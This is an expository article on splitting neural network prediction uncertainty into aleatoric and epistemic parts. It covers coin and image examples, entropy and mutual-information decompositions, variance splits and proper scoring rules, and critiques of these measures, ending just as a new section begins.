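# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in neural network predictions, and checking the separation against ground truth

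## Why a prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons

Machine learning researchers usually divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice) comes from randomness in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek word for knowledge) comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. The division matters for neural networks because they normally output a list of probabilities that doesn't distinguish between the two.

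Two people can both give heads a probability of 50% for different reasons. One has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair. The other has a coin that nobody has examined and that may favour either side, so they have no reason to prefer heads to tails. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show in their survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, how ordinary probability makes the two cases look identical. If every possible bias of the unexamined coin is equally likely, from always tails to always heads, the average probability of heads is one half, the same as for the fair coin. Another of their examples, whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail, involves no chance at all. Someone who knows no Swahili would also give each answer a probability of 50%, but could remove the uncertainty by checking a dictionary.

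New evidence affects the predictions for the two coins differently. Suppose each coin now lands heads eight times in ten tosses. The probability of heads for the tested coin stays at 50%, or very close to it. For the unexamined coin, a person who began by treating all biases as equally likely should now put the probability of heads at 75%.

The same two cases occur in image recognition. A neural network that classifies photographs as cats or dogs, and gives a probability with each answer, could output 50% for either reason. In the first case, the photograph is blurred, and about half of the similar photographs in the training set showed cats. The correct answer is then 50%, and more training on such photographs would not improve it. In the second case, the photograph shows a hairless cat, but every cat in the training set had fur. Any person would recognise the animal at once, and training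 on some labelled photographs of hairless cats would probably fix the problem. A real network may well give a confident wrong answer instead. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that misclassified one test photograph as a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence and another as a stone wall with 88% confidence.

Let x be the input the model receives (here the pixels) and y the outcome it has to predict (cat or dog). The data-generating distribution is the process, usually unknown, that produces inputs and outcomes. For each input, it determines a true conditional distribution, p\*(y|x), which gives the actual probability of each outcome. The probability of cat under p\* is 50% for the blurred photograph and nearly 100% for the hairless cat. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew p\*(y|x), and epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that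 comes from not knowing it. Researchers commonly treat total uncertainty about the outcome as the sum of the two. They disagree about how to quantify the epistemic part, but most would accept these working definitions as a starting point.

Many predictions involve both kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from Kull and Flach, in which a weather forecaster is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%. On another occasion her best estimate is 20%, but she is unsure of it because she lacks data. The 20% prediction involves both kinds of uncertainty, since she does not know the true probability and rain would still be a matter of chance if she did. Ignorance of p\* can also have more than one cause. The family of functions that the developer chose may not contain the right one, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this model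 uncertainty. Or the family may contain the right function but there is too little data to identify it, which they call approximation uncertainty. They expect lack of data to be the main problem for very flexible models such as neural networks.

### What the separation is for

*Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter in the National Academies' 1997 review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, presents an argument that the separation serves no purpose. Before someone flips a coin, the uncertainty about the result is all aleatoric. Once the coin has landed, hidden under a hand, the result is fixed and the uncertainty is all epistemic, but a rational person's bet should not change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians, who express every uncertainty as a probability, often argue similarly that an agent that must decide now needs only the overall probability.

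The argument is sound for a single decision that cannot wait, but often the decision can wait, or somebody can reduce the ignorance in the meantime. As Senge, Bösner and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reliable Classification*, a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis because she is unfamiliar with the disease can consult the literature or ask a colleague. If she is unsure because only half the patients with exactly these findings have the disease, a colleague cannot help. Similarly, a classifier with a reject option, meaning it may decline to answer, can refer the hairless cat to a human expert who will recognize it, but referring the blurred photograph mostly wastes the expert's time.

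The same reasoning can guide how a developer spends a budget. More training data or a better model should help where epistemic uncertainty dominates, but will not help where aleatoric uncertainty does, because no model working from the same inputs will do better. The distinction also matters for single examples in active learning, where an algorithm selects which inputs from a large unlabelled pool people should label next. If it selects the inputs with the most uncertain predictions, it will spend money on blurred photographs whose labels are close to random. An algorithm that could select by epistemic uncertainty alone would choose the photographs of hairless cats instead.

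The kind of uncertainty can matter even for a decision that has to be made today, if its consequences stretch over time. In an example from the earthquake review, a building's estimated hazard later rises above a legal limit, and the owner must strengthen it at great expense. A later fall in the estimate brings only modest gains. An owner should therefore care how far future research might move the estimate, which depends on how much of the present uncertainty research can resolve.

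The distinction also matters when several predictions depend on the same unknown. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on the safety of structures, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an engineer who treats it as randomness may miss this. Both coins have a 1 in 2 chance of landing heads on a single toss, but the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 11 for the unexamined coin, if all biases are equally likely. The chance is higher for the unexamined coin because it has the same bias on every toss. Similarly, a network that is wrong about hairless cats will tend to be wrong about all of them together, while its errors on blurred photographs vary from one photograph to the next.

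### From risk analysis to neural networks

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post from the machine learning conference ICLR, traces the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to seventeenth-century philosophical writing. Their modern technical use developed in risk analysis, where engineers had to assign probabilities to events they could not repeat. For the distinction, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, cite a 1996 article by Stephen Hora, who worked on expert judgement about hazardous waste. The 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, kept the two kinds of uncertainty separate throughout. According to *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, the analysts treated possible disruptions to the site over the 10,000-year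 regulatory period as random, and their uncertainty about the values of many quantities in the calculation as ignorance.

Engineers never fully agreed on the distinction. The earthquake reviewers thought a rigorous separation was too laborious for most studies and, in some respects, arbitrary. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen used a pragmatic definition, calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' term for aleatoric) if the modeller sees none. By this definition, the classification depends on which uncertainties the modeller intends to work on.

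Senge and colleagues brought the distinction into machine learning, using patients with chest pain as their case study. For each of two possible diagnoses, their method checks whether some model that fits the training data well also gives that diagnosis a high probability. If such models exist for both diagnoses, the training data are not enough to choose between them, and the method reports epistemic uncertainty. If no such model exists for either, every well-fitting model gives both diagnoses a probability near 50%, and the method reports aleatoric uncertainty. The method measures both kinds by degree, so a patient can receive some of each.

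Kendall and Gal (2017) brought the idea into deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks, in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. Their motivating example was a fatal accident in May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They suggest that the system might have avoided the crash if it had assigned high uncertainty to that judgement. They identified aleatoric uncertainty with noise in the observations, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty with ignorance of the right network parameters, and built networks that estimate both for every pixel of an image. The aleatoric estimates were high at the edges of objects and for distant objects, while the epistemic estimates were high for things that were rare in the training images, such as people in one example. These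 patterns are what one would hope to see, but the image datasets contained no true uncertainty values to check the estimates against. Kendall and Gal recommended modelling aleatoric uncertainty where data are plentiful or speed is essential, and epistemic uncertainty where data are sparse or safety is at stake.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey then gave the field much of its common vocabulary. By 2024, according to the ICLR Blogposts essay, a new preprint mentioning both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in its title or abstract appeared nearly every day. Criticism has also grown. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) find existing discussions of the two ideas incoherent.

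### The border depends on the inputs

Some of the confusion comes from the word "irreducible", which nearly every definition of aleatoric uncertainty uses. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will develop a disease, the only recorded input is the patient's age, and 20% of 60-year-olds develop the disease. A model trained on a million records will estimate this figure almost perfectly, but it still can't predict which 60-year-olds will fall ill. Its best guess for each of them is "healthy", which is wrong one time in five. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and more records of the same kind will not reduce it.

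Suppose 60-year-olds also take a blood test. One in five tests positive, and 92% of those who test positive fall ill, compared with only 2% of the others. The overall rate is still 20%, but a model that uses both age and test result is wrong for about 3% of patients instead of 20%. Most of the uncertainty that seemed irreducible is gone. The disease is the same, but adding the test result to the input x changes the distribution p\*(y|x), which defines what is random.

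With the test result added, the model has to learn two rates for 60-year-olds instead of one, and only about ten of the fifty records at that age will come from patients who test positive. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap along one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. They say that, in general, adding features lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data.

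"Irreducible" therefore has to mean irreducible given these inputs. Unless the inputs are fixed, the same uncertainty can be labeled either aleatoric or epistemic. Senge and colleagues describe a doctor who starts out knowing nothing relevant about a patient and learns more with each test, and they call her initial ignorance epistemic. For a model that receives only the patient's age, the uncertainty that a blood test would remove is aleatoric. Both usages make sense, because the doctor can order the test while the model has to predict from age alone.

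Engineers found that the split also depends on the choice of model. According to the earthquake reviewers, an analyst can represent future earthquakes as random events scattered over a region, or as the products of particular faults whose number and position are uncertain. For a site in the eastern United States, where little is known about the faults, the two models give about the same total uncertainty, but far more of it is epistemic under the fault model. Systems that can seek information blur the line further. The ICLR Blogposts essay gives the example of a chatbot that can ask its user a follow-up question. Its uncertainty about an ambiguous request looks aleatoric if one considers only the conversation so far, and epistemic if one counts the question it could still ask. The split is still meaningful, because once somebody has fixed the inputs and the process that generates the data,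 p\*(y|x) is fixed too, and the aleatoric uncertainty has a definite value whether or not anyone knows it.

### Nobody observes the split

Scoring a prediction against the outcome does not show how much of the uncertainty came from ignorance. If the coin lands heads, both people who said 50% get the same score. We know how much each person knew about the coin only because we specified it in the example. For a photograph or a patient, p\*(y|x) is unknown, and the records contain only an outcome.

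A model's estimate of the randomness is also uncertain, because the model learned it from limited data. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* illustrates this with the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers infer its long-term statistics from limited past measurements, so those statistics are uncertain too.

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020) note in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* that data sets do not normally contain any "ground truth" uncertainty. Researchers therefore tend to evaluate uncertainty estimates indirectly, for instance by letting a classifier decline the cases it is least sure of and checking that its accuracy on the rest goes up. A method can pass that test while attributing the uncertainty to the wrong source, because the classifier can decline a case without identifying why it is hard. Methods for separating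 the two uncertainties are widely used. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, count almost 40,000 citations for the most prominent papers proposing such methods, and report that the methods are increasingly used in safety-critical applications.

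## How entropy, mutual information and variance divide the uncertainty

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, a method needs a distribution over candidate predictive distributions, called a second-order distribution, rather than a single list of probabilities. For the fair coin, the second-order distribution puts all its weight on "heads with probability 50%", while for the unexamined coin it spreads its weight evenly over every possible bias. The standard measures of epistemic uncertainty quantify this spread.

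### Where the second-order distribution comes from

Bayesian neural networks obtain the distribution using Bayes' rule. The developer chooses a prior, which is a distribution over the network's weights (its adjustable parameters) before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data into a posterior, which gives more probability to settings that fit the data well. Each setting of the weights gives its own prediction for a photograph, so the posterior over weights produces a distribution over predictions. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a large network, so developers draw a limited number of settings and work with those. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) point out in *Prior and Posterior Networks* that the result depends on how accurate and varied the draws are.

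Two other methods only produce samples from the distribution, without giving an explicit formula for it. Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network many times on the same input, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time, so each run gives a slightly different prediction. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starts, and each network provides one sample. Because training takes a lot of computation, an ensemble usually has only five to ten members, according to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022).

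Evidential deep learning trains one network to output the parameters of a second-order distribution. For classification, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) give every bias equal weight, as for the unexamined coin, while (50, 50) concentrate the weight near 50%. The network produces this distribution in a single pass, but ordinary training does not reliably give it a suitable spread.

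The spread of predictions can depend on the method used as well as on what the data leave undetermined. Ulmer and colleagues trained a 50-member ensemble, a dropout network and an evidential network on the same petal measurements from three species of iris. At a test point far from all the training data and about equally distant from the three species, the ensemble and dropout predictions mostly favoured two of the species, while the evidential network spread its weight almost evenly over all possible predictions.

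### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If a distribution θ gives outcome y the probability θ(y), its entropy is

H(θ) = −Σ θ(y) log θ(y),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

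Now let θ stand for a candidate from the second-order distribution, let E[...] stand for the average over all candidates, and let m be the average prediction, so that m(y) = E[θ(y)]. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, H(m). To split it, first replace the m(y) in front of the logarithm with the average that defines it:

H(m) = −Σ m(y) log m(y) = −E[Σ θ(y) log m(y)].

Next, write log m(y) as log θ(y) − log(θ(y)/m(y)). The expression then separates into two averages:

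H(m) = E[−Σ θ(y) log θ(y)] + E[Σ θ(y) log(θ(y)/m(y))].

The first average, E[H(θ)], is the average entropy of the candidates, called the conditional entropy. It is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty because, if we knew which candidate was right, only that candidate's entropy would remain. Since we don't know, we average over the candidates.

The sum inside the second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of θ from m, written D(θ, m) here. It measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The second average is therefore the average divergence of the candidates from their mean. This quantity is the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown candidate, and it serves as the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It is zero only if all the candidates agree. In short:

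entropy of the average prediction = conditional entropy + mutual information.

Suppose an ensemble has two members, and each gives a probability that a photograph shows a cat. In all three cases below, the average probability is 50%, so the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of that average, is 1 bit.

| Probability of cat from the two members | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
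|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, both members give each class a probability of one half, so the whole bit counts as aleatoric, as one would hope for the blurred photograph. In the last row, each member gives all its probability to a different class, so the whole bit counts as epistemic. The middle row has both kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of each member's prediction averages 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between members accounts for the other 0.53.

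Ulmer and colleagues give exact formulas for both parts when the distribution is Dirichlet, so no sampling is needed. For the unexamined coin, the parameters (1, 1) give 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The parameters (50, 50) give 0.99 and 0.01 bits.

The size of an ensemble also limits the mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy of a uniform random choice among the members. For an ensemble of five, that limit is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. With 1,000 classes, the total uncertainty can reach about 10 bits, but the epistemic part measured by a five-member ensemble is still at most about 2.3 bits, however little its members have learned.

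### From choosing labels to measuring ignorance

Machine learning researchers first used this difference of entropies to decide which data to collect. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to find the unlabelled input whose label would give the most information about a model's parameters. The natural score is the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior over the parameters once the label is known. This score is very hard to compute directly, because the posterior may cover a huge or infinite number of parameters, and computing the score means updating the posterior for every candidate input and every label that input might receive.

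They avoided the problem by using the symmetry of mutual information. The label would reveal as much about the parameters as the parameters would reveal about the label. What the parameters would reveal about the label is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the candidates' predictions. Both entropies are over the possible labels only. For a two-class problem, each is the entropy of a coin toss, and computing it requires only the current posterior. The score is highest for inputs on which the individual candidates are confident but their average prediction is uncertain, so Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

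Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used the same quantity, mutual information, to measure epistemic uncertainty and the conditional entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. They tested the split on small problems where they had set the noise themselves. In one, the outcome followed a wave, the noise varied along it, and most of the 750 training points lay in three clusters. The epistemic estimate was high in the gaps between the clusters, where data were scarce, but the total uncertainty did not distinguish those regions.

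The researchers then let the model choose its own additional training data over 150 rounds, using either epistemic or total uncertainty. They scored each version by the log-likelihood of test data (higher is better). Choosing by epistemic uncertainty scored −1.79 on the wave, against −1.92 for total uncertainty, and 1.18 against 0.57 on a simulated system with more complicated noise. On a third problem the scores were almost the same, −2.04 and −2.06, because total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together. The split was useful where the noise and the gaps in the data lay in different places. These were toy problems, and the networks had only two hidden layers of 20 units.

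### The version for numerical outcomes

When the outcome is a number, such as a temperature or a distance, researchers usually split the variance instead. The tool is the law of total variance. If each candidate has its own mean and its own variance, then

total variance = average of the candidates' variances + variance of the candidates' means.

The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty because it is the scatter that each candidate predicts would remain if it were correct. The second estimates epistemic uncertainty because it measures how far apart the candidates' central predictions are.

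Suppose an ensemble has two members, one predicting a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the other a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 4. The aleatoric part is the average of the variances, 2.5. The epistemic part is the variance of the means, 1. The total, 3.5, should equal the variance of an outcome drawn from a member picked at random. The average square of the outcome is 2 for the first member (1² + 1) and 13 for the second (3² + 4), or 7.5 overall. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, 2² = 4, leaves 3.5.

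Variance is in squared units, so Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots when the unit matters. In the example, this gives a total standard deviation of about 1.9, with 1.6 for the aleatoric part and 1 for the epistemic part. Unlike the variances, these standard deviations do not add up to the total.

The entropy split also works for numerical outcomes, and Depeweg and colleagues derived both versions. However, the aleatoric part is harder to interpret for these outcomes, because the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative and depends on the units. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an entropy of about −1.3 bits, or about 5.4 bits if measured in centimetres. The mutual information is never negative and does not depend on the units.

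### Mutual information as expected regret

One way to justify measuring ignorance by the candidates' divergence from their mean is to ask how much the ignorance adds to a forecaster's loss. Suppose she must announce a probability q(y) for every outcome y, and loses −log q(y) when y occurs. This is log loss, which is commonly used to train classifiers. She believes that one of the candidates is the true distribution but doesn't know which, and the second-order distribution describes her uncertainty.

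If θ is the true candidate, her expected loss from announcing q is −Σ θ(y) log q(y). Averaging over the candidates gives −Σ m(y) log q(y), which equals H(m) + D(m, q). The divergence D(m, q) is never negative, and it is zero when q equals m. Her best announcement is therefore the average prediction m, which gives her an expected loss of H(m), the total uncertainty.

Suppose instead that someone will tell her the true candidate, θ, before she makes her announcement. She will then announce θ and lose H(θ) on average. Since she does not yet know which candidate it will be, she expects to lose E[H(θ)], the conditional entropy. The mutual information is the difference between the two expected losses, H(m) − E[H(θ)].

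The mutual information is therefore the extra log loss that a Bayesian forecaster expects because she does not know which candidate is true. This extra loss is called regret, which is a predictor's expected loss minus that of the Bayes-optimal predictor, the one she would use if she knew the true distribution. If the two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, she predicts 0.5 and her log loss is 1 bit. Knowing which member was right would reduce her expected loss to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

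Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, proved this equality and used it to define epistemic uncertainty for any loss. They define it as the lowest expected loss achievable by learning from the data, minus the lowest expected loss achievable if the true parameters were known. They showed that it is never negative and that, on average, it does not grow as data accumulate. For log loss and a smooth model with d parameters, they also showed that it is at most about d/(2n) nats when the number of examples n is very large (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). This bound is of little use for networks with more parameters than training examples.

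The same argument works for squared error. The forecaster now announces a single number a and loses the square of its distance from the outcome. Under a candidate with mean μ and variance v, her expected loss is v + (μ − a)². Averaged over the candidates, this is smallest when a is the average of their means, and it then equals the average variance plus the variance of the means. If she knew the true candidate, she would announce its mean, and her expected loss would average only the average variance. Her regret is the difference, the variance of the means, which is the epistemic part of the variance split and, in Bayesian terms, the posterior variance of the mean. For the normal distributions above, she would announce 2 and expect to lose 3.5, of which 1 comes from not knowing which member is right.

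Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, also apply squared error to classification, coding each class as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. A candidate that gives the class probability θ has variance θ(1 − θ). The aleatoric part is the average of θ(1 − θ) across candidates, and the epistemic part is the variance of θ across candidates. They calculate both parts for each class, so a doctor can see, for example, that a network is unsure about lymphoma but not about melanoma.

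### Any proper scoring rule gives a split

Log loss and squared error are both proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a loss to each pair of announced distribution and outcome. It is proper if forecasters minimize the loss they expect by announcing what they believe, which *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes as "honesty is the best policy". It is strictly proper if every other announcement has a higher expected loss.

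The argument about the forecaster requires only that the scoring rule be proper. For any such rule, the total uncertainty is the expected loss from announcing the average prediction, the aleatoric part is the expected loss from announcing the true candidate, and the epistemic part is the difference. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, worked this out for several rules and showed that the regret is always a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex (bowl-shaped) function and a straight line that touches it at one point. For the function x², the gap is the squared difference between two numbers, and for negative entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

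Changing the scoring rule changes the numbers, even for the same candidates. The table shows three splits for the members that gave 0.9 and 0.1. Zero-one loss is 1 for the wrong class and 0 for the right one. It is proper but not strictly proper, because predicting 60% leads to the same choice of class as predicting 90%.

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
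| Log loss (bits) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 53% |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 64% |
| Zero-one loss | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% |

The units differ, so only the shares are comparable, and they range from about half to four fifths. None of the three is the correct share in general, because each is based on a different loss. Suppose the two members give 0.9 and 0.6 instead. Under log loss the epistemic part is 0.09 bits. Under zero-one loss it is zero, because both members predict "cat" and knowing which was right would not change the choice. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) makes the same distinction between uncertainty about the outcome and uncertainty about the best decision.

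Disagreement can be measured in more than one way, even for a single loss. Mutual information assumes that the forecaster announces the average prediction. Hofman and colleagues instead assume that she announces the prediction of a randomly chosen candidate, which they think represents her beliefs more faithfully. The epistemic part then becomes the average divergence between pairs of candidates. For candidates that predict 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.27 bits instead of 0.53. Adding the aleatoric part gives 1.74 bits, more than the entropy of any two-way outcome. For candidates that predict 1 and 0, the pairwise measure is infinite, because half the time she announces probability 0 for an outcome to which the other candidate assigns probability 1. Kotelevskii and Panov derive both measures from the same regret, and the measures differ only in whether the forecaster announces the average prediction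 or a random candidate's.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) prove in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the entropy split for classes and the variance split for numbers, which researchers had treated as separate proposals, are the same law of total variance with different measures of distance. Ordinary variance uses the squared difference between an outcome and a prediction as the distance. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence is used instead, the average distance of the outcomes from the average prediction is the entropy of that prediction. The part within each candidate is the conditional entropy, and the part between candidates is the mutual information.

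For numerical outcomes, their proof covers squared error but not log loss. A forecaster can be certain about a class, but certainty about an exact number has no probability density, so it has no finite log loss. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) handles log loss for continuous outcomes separately for the same reason. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives total, aleatoric and epistemic measures for numerical outcomes from several other scoring rules that avoid this difficulty.

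### The numbers come from the model's own beliefs

These calculations use only the second-order distribution, not the true conditional distribution p\*(y|x). The aleatoric and epistemic terms add up exactly to the total uncertainty even if the second-order distribution is badly wrong.

Suppose the training data for a five-member ensemble includes no hairless cats, and all five members give a hairless cat a 99% probability of being a dog. The total uncertainty is 0.08 bits, all of it aleatoric, and the epistemic part is zero. The arithmetic is correct, but both parts are wrong. The animal is plainly a cat, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The actual regret is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, because the ensemble gave the right answer a probability of only 1%. The expected regret was zero because all five members made the same prediction.

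Expected and real regret agree if the true parameters are drawn from the learner's prior and the data come from the learner's own model, two conditions that Xu and Raginsky explicitly assume. For the unexamined coin, the calculation assumed that every bias is equally likely and gave 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If the coin comes from a mint that does produce every bias equally often, 0.28 bits is the average regret of someone who predicts 50% for the mint's coins. If the mint makes only fair coins, the real regret is zero, and if it makes only two-headed coins, it is 1 bit. The calculation gives 0.28 bits in all three cases.

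The aleatoric estimate depends just as much on beliefs. When the coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses, the epistemic estimate falls from 0.28 to 0.06 bits, as it should. But the aleatoric estimate rises from 0.72 to 0.75 bits, although the coin is no more random than before. Wimmer and colleagues describe conditional entropy as the learner's current best guess at the true aleatoric uncertainty, and note that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it.

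Approximating the posterior adds another source of error. Depeweg and colleagues used the same model and data to compare several approximations against a slow sampling method that they treated as the gold standard. One setting of their approximation split the uncertainty similarly to the sampling method, but other settings, including the widely used variational Bayes, did not.

Alamri and colleagues add a comparison with the true distribution, p\*(y|x), to their formula. They consider drawing outcomes from the model's predictions and scoring them against p\*(y|x), and they show that the expected loss has three parts. Two are the conditional entropy and the disagreement among candidates, in a form that covers any strictly proper scoring rule. The third, which they call grounding, is the divergence between the average prediction and p\*(y|x). A developer can compute the first two from the network's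 outputs alone, but needs p\*(y|x) to compute the third.

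## Objections to entropy and mutual information as measures

A badly wrong second-order distribution gives a wrong split whichever formula you use. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the entropy measures can misdescribe a person's uncertainty even when the second-order distribution represents her beliefs exactly. They list six properties that measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have, and argue that the entropy measures lack several of them. They conclude that mutual information quantifies conflict between candidate predictions rather than ignorance.

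### The six properties

With two classes, one can picture a second-order distribution as weight spread along a line from 0 to 1. Most of the properties concern what should happen to the measures when that weight moves.

| Property | Requirement | Do the entropy measures meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | No uncertainty is negative. | Yes |
| A1 | Epistemic uncertainty is zero if all the weight is on one candidate. | Yes |
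| A2 | Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when the weight is spread evenly over all candidates. | Total: yes. Mutual information: no |
| A3 | Spreading the weight out around the same average prediction raises epistemic and total uncertainty (strict version), or at least does not lower them (weak version). | Mutual information: yes, strictly. Total: weak version only |
| A4 | Shifting the whole belief towards equal probabilities, without changing its shape, raises aleatoric and total uncertainty, or at least does not lower them. | Total: yes. Conditional entropy: not always, if the belief is lopsided |
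| A5 | Shifting the whole belief, without changing its shape, leaves epistemic uncertainty the same. | No |

The entry for mutual information under A3 contradicts Wimmer and colleagues, who state that mutual information breaks A3. In their example, a belief split between 0.45 and 0.95 changes to one spread evenly from 0 to 1. This moves the average prediction from 0.7 to 0.5, so A3, which covers only beliefs that spread out around the same average, does not apply. Mutual information also rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. Sale and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on label-wise measures, proved that mutual information always rises when a belief spreads out around the same average. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) shows that the epistemic part from any strictly proper scoring rule never falls in that case. Toure and Stephens (2026) repeat the claim that mutual information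 breaks A3 in *Not Just How Much, But Where*.

Total uncertainty fails the strict version of A3 because the entropy of the average prediction depends only on the average. The case against mutual information is that it fails A2 and A5.

### Should complete ignorance score lower than a conflict?

The main counterexample concerns A2. Someone who considers every bias of the unexamined coin equally likely has 1 bit of total uncertainty, but only 0.28 bits of it are mutual information, even though researchers often interpret this belief as complete ignorance. The other 0.72 bits, or 1/(2 ln 2), are the entropy of a toss averaged over all biases.

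She then learns that the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability. As with two ensemble members that predict 1 and 0, the whole bit of uncertainty now counts as mutual information, the maximum for two outcomes. Mutual information is supposed to measure her ignorance, yet it has more than tripled after she ruled out every bias except two. Wimmer and colleagues find this unacceptable. They also object that most of her uncertainty counted as aleatoric at the start, when she had no evidence that the coin was random at all.

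The defence of mutual information is that it measures exactly how much her expected log loss would fall if she learned the coin's bias before the toss. For the unexamined coin the fall is modest, because the coin may well be nearly fair, and knowing that would hardly help her predict the result. For the joke-shop coin, knowing the bias tells her the result. Mutual information rose because she learned that all of her uncertainty could be removed.

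Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, also want the split belief to score highest. They imagine a machine that lights up red or green when someone presses a button, and always shows the same colour. One press removes all uncertainty about the colour, so the epistemic uncertainty before that press should be maximal. In their view, epistemic uncertainty depends on how much the possible models' predictions differ, not on how many models there are. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, accordingly rewrote the property to require that, among beliefs with no aleatoric uncertainty, the even split between certain outcomes scores highest.

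Two of the six properties, A2 and strict A3, also conflict on this point. If we replace each coin of bias θ in the uniform belief with a two-headed coin with probability θ, and with a two-tailed coin otherwise, each replacement keeps the same average chance of heads, and the weight ends up split evenly between 0 and 1. The split belief is therefore a spread-out version of the uniform belief with the same average. Strict A3 requires it to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform belief, and A2 requires it to have no more, so no measure can satisfy both. A2 and the weak version of A3 together require the two beliefs to have equal epistemic uncertainty. A measure that gives the uniform belief, which represents ignorance, a strictly higher score must violate even weak A3.

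A2 and weak A3 together require the uniform and split beliefs to have the same total uncertainty, so the conflict also undermines a related complaint by Wimmer and colleagues. They think it counterintuitive that both beliefs have a total of 1 bit, since a person with the uniform belief knows nothing and a person with the split belief knows a good deal.

It is also doubtful that a uniform belief represents ignorance. A person who knows nothing about a coin's bias also knows nothing about its chance of landing heads twice in a row. But if she spreads her belief evenly over the bias, she must assign a 71% probability to the chance of two heads being below one half. Hofman and colleagues make the same point about models, where an even spread over possible models normally gives an uneven spread over predictions. Wimmer and colleagues themselves note that a uniform distribution cannot distinguish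 someone who knows nothing from someone who knows that a mint produces every bias equally often. This is a reason to doubt that any single probability distribution can express ignorance, and it applies to every measure that takes such a distribution as input.

The counterexample shows that calling mutual information "ignorance" is misleading, but not that the measure is incoherent. A developer who sees 0.28 bits out of 1 could conclude that the model has learned most of what there is to learn, when it has seen no data.

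### The same spread in a different place

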